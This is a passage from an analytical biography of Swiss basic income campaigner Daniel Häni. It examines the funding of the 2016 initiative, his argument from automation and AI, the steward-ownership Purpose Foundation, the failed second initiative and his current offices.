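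Häni and Kovce answered that voters were deciding only on the principle. Häni thought the choice between a consumption tax and other taxes could wait until afterwards, and Kovce stressed that nothing would happen overnight. This describes the initiative fairly but doesn't help with the incentive problem, because any sum large enough to live on has to be funded, and a tax on spending also reduces what an hour's work will buy.

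Eichenberger suggested a one-off starting capital of 100,000 francs instead, equal to 40 months of the proposed basic income. If the state paid it to everyone reaching adulthood, roughly 85,000 people a year, it would cost about 8.5 billion francs annually. The grant would give young people some of the freedom Häni wants at a small fraction of the cost of a basic income, but not lasting security, since they could lose the whole sum in a failed business.

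### Machines for diligence and obedience

Häni also argues that automation will make a basic income necessary. In January 2016 he told Spiegel Online that computers and robots would soon do everything that can be computed, leaving people only a handful of traditional jobs. According to BIEN's account of the interview, he and Kovce thought nobody could seriously expect a return to the full employment of the 1970s.

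In April 2016 Häni said that the future would no longer need hard-working, obedient people but free spirits who decide for themselves how to use their abilities. In an interview with the news agency Pressenza, summarised in BIEN's *Daniel Häni*, he said "We no longer need to be diligent and obedient", because robots work around the clock and do what people program them to do. He called basic income an initiative against laziness, and warned that people would starve amid abundance unless society separated basic income from labour. Unternehmen Mitte's *Press Inquiries* lists a Swissinfo interview with him from May 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, entitled "There are machines for diligence and obedience".

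The company's list of press coverage on basic income ends in September 2023 and contains nothing by Häni on the AI systems that have since revived the subject. These systems do far more kinds of work than the robots of 2016, which supports half of his argument by making large job losses easier to imagine. But they also write, design and solve unfamiliar problems without a programmer's step-by-step instructions, which weakens the other half, that such work would remain for free spirits.

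The argument from machines also fits badly with the campaign's funding model, in which the levy on earnings was to supply 62 per cent of the money. If robots take most of the jobs, most of those earnings disappear just when more people depend on the basic income. Götz Werner's tax on consumption would hold up better, because people would still buy what the robots made. Taxes on profits or capital would reach the owners of the machines more directly.

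### The forecasts of 2016 and the debate in 2026

Häni's interviewer at Spiegel Online objected that people had been wrongly predicting the end of work since the 1950s. Häni answered that this time was different. He said that Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, favoured a basic income, and that a senior figure at the software company SAP feared society would fall apart without one. He also cited a study for the World Economic Forum that predicted industrialised countries would lose five million jobs by 2020.

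The years that followed did not bear him out. Germany had a record 45 million people in work in 2019, and unemployment in the United States fell to its lowest level in fifty years. The pandemic caused the job losses of 2020. These figures don't prove the study wrong, because employment might have grown even faster without automation. But the net loss of five million jobs it forecast was less than 0.3 per cent of the nearly 1.9 billion workers in the 15 large economies it covered, and was no evidence that only a handful of jobs would remain.

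Wolfgang Engler, a Berlin sociologist and a more cautious supporter of basic income, had argued for it in 2005 because he expected mass unemployment. He admitted to Brauck in 2016 that Germany had enjoyed a labour boom instead. He still thought that people should not have to work in order to count for something, a reason that doesn't depend on any forecast.

The Swiss government was sceptical in 2016. It said in its briefing that earlier industrial revolutions had created new jobs in the long run, and that education and unemployment insurance were the right tools for the transition. It argued that a basic income mainly changes the incentive to work and so does little to help people adapt.

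By late 2026 this confidence had weakened in neighbouring Germany. At the government's digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether AI made a basic income necessary. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026), Merz said that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that politicians would have to think about such questions. He did not endorse a basic income, but his party would usually have rejected the idea outright. *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had gone further in October, keeping basic income under consideration as a response to upheaval in the labour market. A working group of the German Greens, LAG Grundeinkommen NDS (2026), announced a motion on AI and basic income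 for the party's conference in December.

Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number, according to *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026). If she is right, the difficulty will be moving people from old jobs to new ones rather than a lack of work, and the Swiss government's 2016 answer still has some force.

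The heads of AI companies expect more disruption. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would pay for it by taxing the companies concerned or raising the tax on capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough, and wants citizens to own a share of the wealth AI produces. Both proposals take money from the owners of the machines, so they avoid the weakness of a levy on wages.

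Amodei's support depends on how many jobs disappear, whereas Häni's never depended entirely on that. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the association behind the German pilot, is closer to Häni. Mureithi reports her view that people need a secure income before a crisis in the labour market, and that waiting until the jobs have gone would be a mistake.

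## Public roles since the vote, 2016–2026

Before the vote, Häni helped to start the Swiss Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward-ownership, the form of ownership that he and his partners now claim for their coffeehouse. Purpose Economy lists him as a co-founder and a board member since 2015. The coffeehouse's chronology points to December of that year, six months before the vote.

### The Purpose Foundation

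Häni's profile gives only the first names of his partners at the foundation, Armin and Ernst. Armin is probably Armin Steuernagel, a German entrepreneur who helped found the wider Purpose group.

The Purpose group consists of separate organizations that share a brand. The non-profit Purpose Foundation does research, education and advocacy, and offers its materials for free. Purpose Consulting advises founders on how to structure ownership and pass a company on. Purpose Ventures invests in young businesses, and Purpose Evergreen Capital invests in small and medium-sized ones. Häni's seat is on the non-profit side, and his profile lists no role in the investment companies.

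These investment companies exist because steward-ownership makes it harder to raise money. Ordinary investors in a young company expect to profit by selling their stake later, which steward-ownership rules out. A steward-owned company needs investors who will accept a limited return or wait a long time for it.

A second difficulty is that owners can usually change their own rules. Partners who write a ban on selling the company into its articles can vote to delete the ban when a good offer arrives. The group's answer, currently available in Germany and Switzerland, is a "veto share", which lets an outside body block such a change but leaves the owners to run the business.

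At the Unternehmen Mitte, the landlord plays much the same role through the lease. But a lease constrains only a business that needs its building. The Mitte would find it hard to replace a grand hall in the middle of Basel, but a software company could simply move out. The veto share extends the principle to such companies. Both arrangements depend on a third party that is willing to refuse people it knows well, perhaps decades later.

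Purpose Economy quotes Häni as saying, "Responsible action is the highest value in our economic system." This works better as a statement of what he would like ownership rules to encourage than as a description of the present economy, which it portrays too favorably.

Steward ownership has critics. In February 2024 Samy Sharaf, a researcher in the law faculty at LMU Munich, published an article on a proposed German legal form for steward-owned companies. Its title included the term "governance-washing", which implies that companies adopt virtuous ownership rules for show. Two German organisations that Sharaf had mentioned, Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum and Purpose Stiftung, replied with *Einordnung des Artikels „Governance-Washing in der GmgV“*. The argument is about German law, not Häni's Swiss foundation, but the suspicion applies to the whole movement. The best answer would be a record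 of steward-owned companies that kept to their rules after tempting offers from buyers.

### Swiss votes for Germans

Häni's next public cause was direct democracy. *Unternehmen Mitte*'s press list has two German newspaper articles from the summer of 2017: "Swiss export hit" in the Süddeutsche Zeitung on 29 August, and "He wants more democracy" in Die Zeit on 14 September, ten days before Germany's federal election. The headlines suggest he was recommending national referendums to Germans, whose constitution gives citizens no way to force one on an ordinary law. No German government has since introduced such a procedure.

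The cause followed naturally from the campaign, in which Häni had cared more about the debate than the result. As early as 2014, the business magazine Brand eins ran an article headlined "You have to do democracy yourself".

But he had formed this view while campaigning for an initiative that was almost certain to lose. The result matters a great deal when an initiative passes. In 2009 Swiss voters banned new minarets against their government's advice, and the lively debate was little comfort to Swiss Muslims. Opponents of national votes in Germany often cite this ban.

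### A majority in April 2020

The coronavirus pandemic brought Häni back to basic income. The lockdown also hurt his trade, and in April 2020 the Basler Zeitung explained why Switzerland's largest coffeehouse was now selling asparagus. In May he gave Swissinfo the interview about machines, diligence and obedience. In July a regional programme of the broadcaster SRF reported that the virus had put basic income "back on the table".

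Public support for a basic income seemed to have grown a lot by April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. That month, Fossati, Knotz and colleagues asked about 1,500 people living in Switzerland the exact question from the 2016 ballot, in an online survey described in *Unterstützung für die Schwächsten*. They found 63.4 per cent in favour, compared with 23.1 per cent of voters in 2016. Support was again higher among French speakers (72.5 per cent) than among German speakers (60 per cent).

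Fossati and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. Voters in 2016 had just been through a long public debate, while survey respondents may not have realised that a basic income could mean higher taxes. Fewer than half of eligible voters took part in 2016. The survey's sample, by contrast, matched the resident population by age, sex, language region and education, so it could also include foreigners, who cannot vote in national referendums.

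Low turnout cannot explain much of the difference. About 99 per cent of non-voters would have had to support the proposal for 63.4 per cent of the 2016 electorate to have been in favour. Polls shortly before the vote came close to the result, so surveys on this subject are not always so far out. The missing debate about taxes probably explains more. In 2016 people had spent months hearing about the cost, and in April 2020 many of them had suddenly seen how quickly an income could disappear.

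The government did not introduce a basic income, but it spent heavily on supporting people and businesses. Fossati and colleagues consider some of this aid not far from a basic income, because recipients had to repay it only over a very long time or not at all. The resemblance is loose, however, since the aid went to people and firms that the crisis had hit especially hard, and Häni wants to abolish the requirement to show need.

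### The second initiative

Fossati and colleagues wondered whether the new support would last into normal times. Campaigners could soon test this with a second popular initiative. Its committee submitted the text for official review in July 2021 and began collecting signatures that September. According to IamExpat's *2.500 Swiss francs a month*, the organisers said that the pandemic had returned basic income to public debate and that they wanted to recognise unpaid work such as care and home schooling.

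Häni did not join the second committee. Heidelberger (2025), in *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Leben in Würde»*, names only Oswald Sigg, Ina Praetorius and Ursula Piffaretti as members of both the first and second committees. Häni criticised the new proposal in the press.

Häni and Sigg disagreed about funding. Vagueness on this point had been one of the main criticisms of the first initiative in 2016, so the new text included a paragraph on it. Sigg explained that taxes on the financial sector and on technology companies would help pay for the basic income, while taxes on wages would fall. He had suggested a similar measure, a tiny tax on money transactions, in *Unconditional income could pave way for future*, a Swissinfo interview from the first campaign. Häni objected that a basic income needed no extra money, because "the money is already there".

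He was defending his usual model, in which the basic income replaces part of a wage. IamExpat, however, described the 2,500 francs in the new proposal as coming on top of existing wages. If they did, the new money required would rise from 25 billion francs a year to about 153 billion, based on the government's figures for the first initiative.

Even so, Häni was not quite right, because his own model still needed the 25 billion. Sigg's taxes would also have taken less from people's wages. The weakness of these taxes is that banks and technology companies can move their business abroad more easily than a nurse can.

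Employers disliked both versions. Within days of the launch, the business federation economiesuisse responded with *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen: Die Geister sind nicht totzukriegen* (2021), whose title compares the idea to ghosts that can't be killed off. The federation warned that massive tax increases would make Switzerland less attractive to business. Its chief economist, Rudolf Minsch, said that Switzerland had no need to take refuge in utopias. Häni, by contrast, had seen the country's prosperity as a reason to pursue a basic income.

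### How the signature drive failed

The collection went badly, and the organisers nearly gave up twice. In October 2022 a new team of 21 people took over with the committee's approval, as described in *Save the universal basic income initiative!* on the crowdfunding platform wemakeit. They believed they needed another 50,000 signatures in three months. Each signature cost two to three francs in printing, postage, advertising and staff, and they were about 150,000 francs short.

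They asked the public for 25,000 francs. By mid-January, 131 people had pledged 15,350. The platform pays nothing to projects that miss their target.

By then the money no longer mattered. On 10 January 2023 the team announced that it had only 65,000 signatures, 10,000 fewer than it had thought, because of "a mistake and a misunderstanding". A growing share were also invalid, so it needed 130,000 to 135,000 in total to be sure of 100,000 valid ones. It would have had to collect as many signatures in seven weeks as it had in sixteen months. wemakeit's *Sammlung abgebrochen* (2023) contains this update and the final one, from 23 January, in which the team told donors that the drive had definitely failed. The Federal Chancellery confirmed the failure in March.

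The committee blamed a lack of media interest, Heidelberger reports. Häni and Enno Schmidt had been good at attracting journalists, so their absence may have hurt the drive. But their local following would not have rescued it. At the validity rate the team expected, about 49,000 of the drive's 65,000 signatures were valid. Even with as many additional signatures as the two Basel cantons supplied for the first initiative, the total would have been less than 70,000.

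The failure doesn't prove that the support of April 2020 had vanished. Signature drives depend on money, organisation and volunteers as well as public opinion, and the first initiative easily collected enough signatures but lost the vote by more than three to one. Still, a campaign that really had the support of 63 per cent of the population should have found signatures easier to get.

### Pilots in the cities

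Supporters then turned back to towns and cities, where several local projects were in preparation. The proposal for Bern had begun in the city parliament, where members of several left-wing and centrist groups called for a time-limited trial in 2021. In *Durchführung eines Pilotversuches zum bedingungslosen Grundeinkommen in der Stadt Bern*, Bill, Chukwunyere and colleagues (2021) justified the trial by citing questions still open after 2016: whether a basic income makes people passive or frees them to take on new commitments, how high it should be and how to pay for it.

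A city trial could help answer the first question, as the German pilot later did, but both could reveal little about funding. Häni had no part in the Bern proposal, which came from local politicians. A pilot also fits poorly with his campaigning. He had asked the whole country to decide on a principle, and a trial postpones that decision until researchers have reported on a few hundred people.

### Back to the coffeehouse

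Häni's later work on basic income has mostly reached smaller audiences. After the interviews of 2020, the company's list of coverage contains only an article in the art magazine Kunstforum International in May 2021 and one on the website philosophie.ch in September 2023, on whether a basic income could make people freer. His eight-page chapter on the first initiative also appeared in 2023, at the front of a collection on whether basic income is a utopia, an ideology or an ethically justifiable goal. The "vision" in the chapter's title is much closer to the "cultural impulse" of 2008 than to the funding paragraph of 2021.

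The coffeehouse remains his main public platform. In March 2022 it held an event with the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, and its programme now includes political talks, a podcast and a puppet theatre. In April 2024 Häni gave the local television station Telebasel an interview about the company's first 25 years. The company's press list has no entries after July 2024, so it does not cover the tenth anniversary of the vote on 5 June 2026.

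He holds several offices besides. Swiss Graph, a website of company data, lists three current positions:

- At Unternehmen Mitte GmbH, the company that runs the coffeehouse, he chairs the management.
- At Pneumatit AG, which sells an additive intended to make concrete buildings more pleasant to live in, he sits on the board. Purpose Economy counts the company as steward-owned.
- At the Revivis Foundation he is also a board member.

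In each of them he can sign only together with a second person, so he cannot commit the organisation on his own.

His profile at Purpose Economy also lists him on the boards of the Swiss Purpose Foundation and the Kulturimpuls Foundation, which he co-founded during the basic income campaign. Swiss Graph lists neither position, so either its data are incomplete or the profile is out of date. According to the profile, he also advises companies and individuals, mediates disputes and takes part in the Public Secrets Ensemble, which is listed in the coffeehouse's cultural programme.
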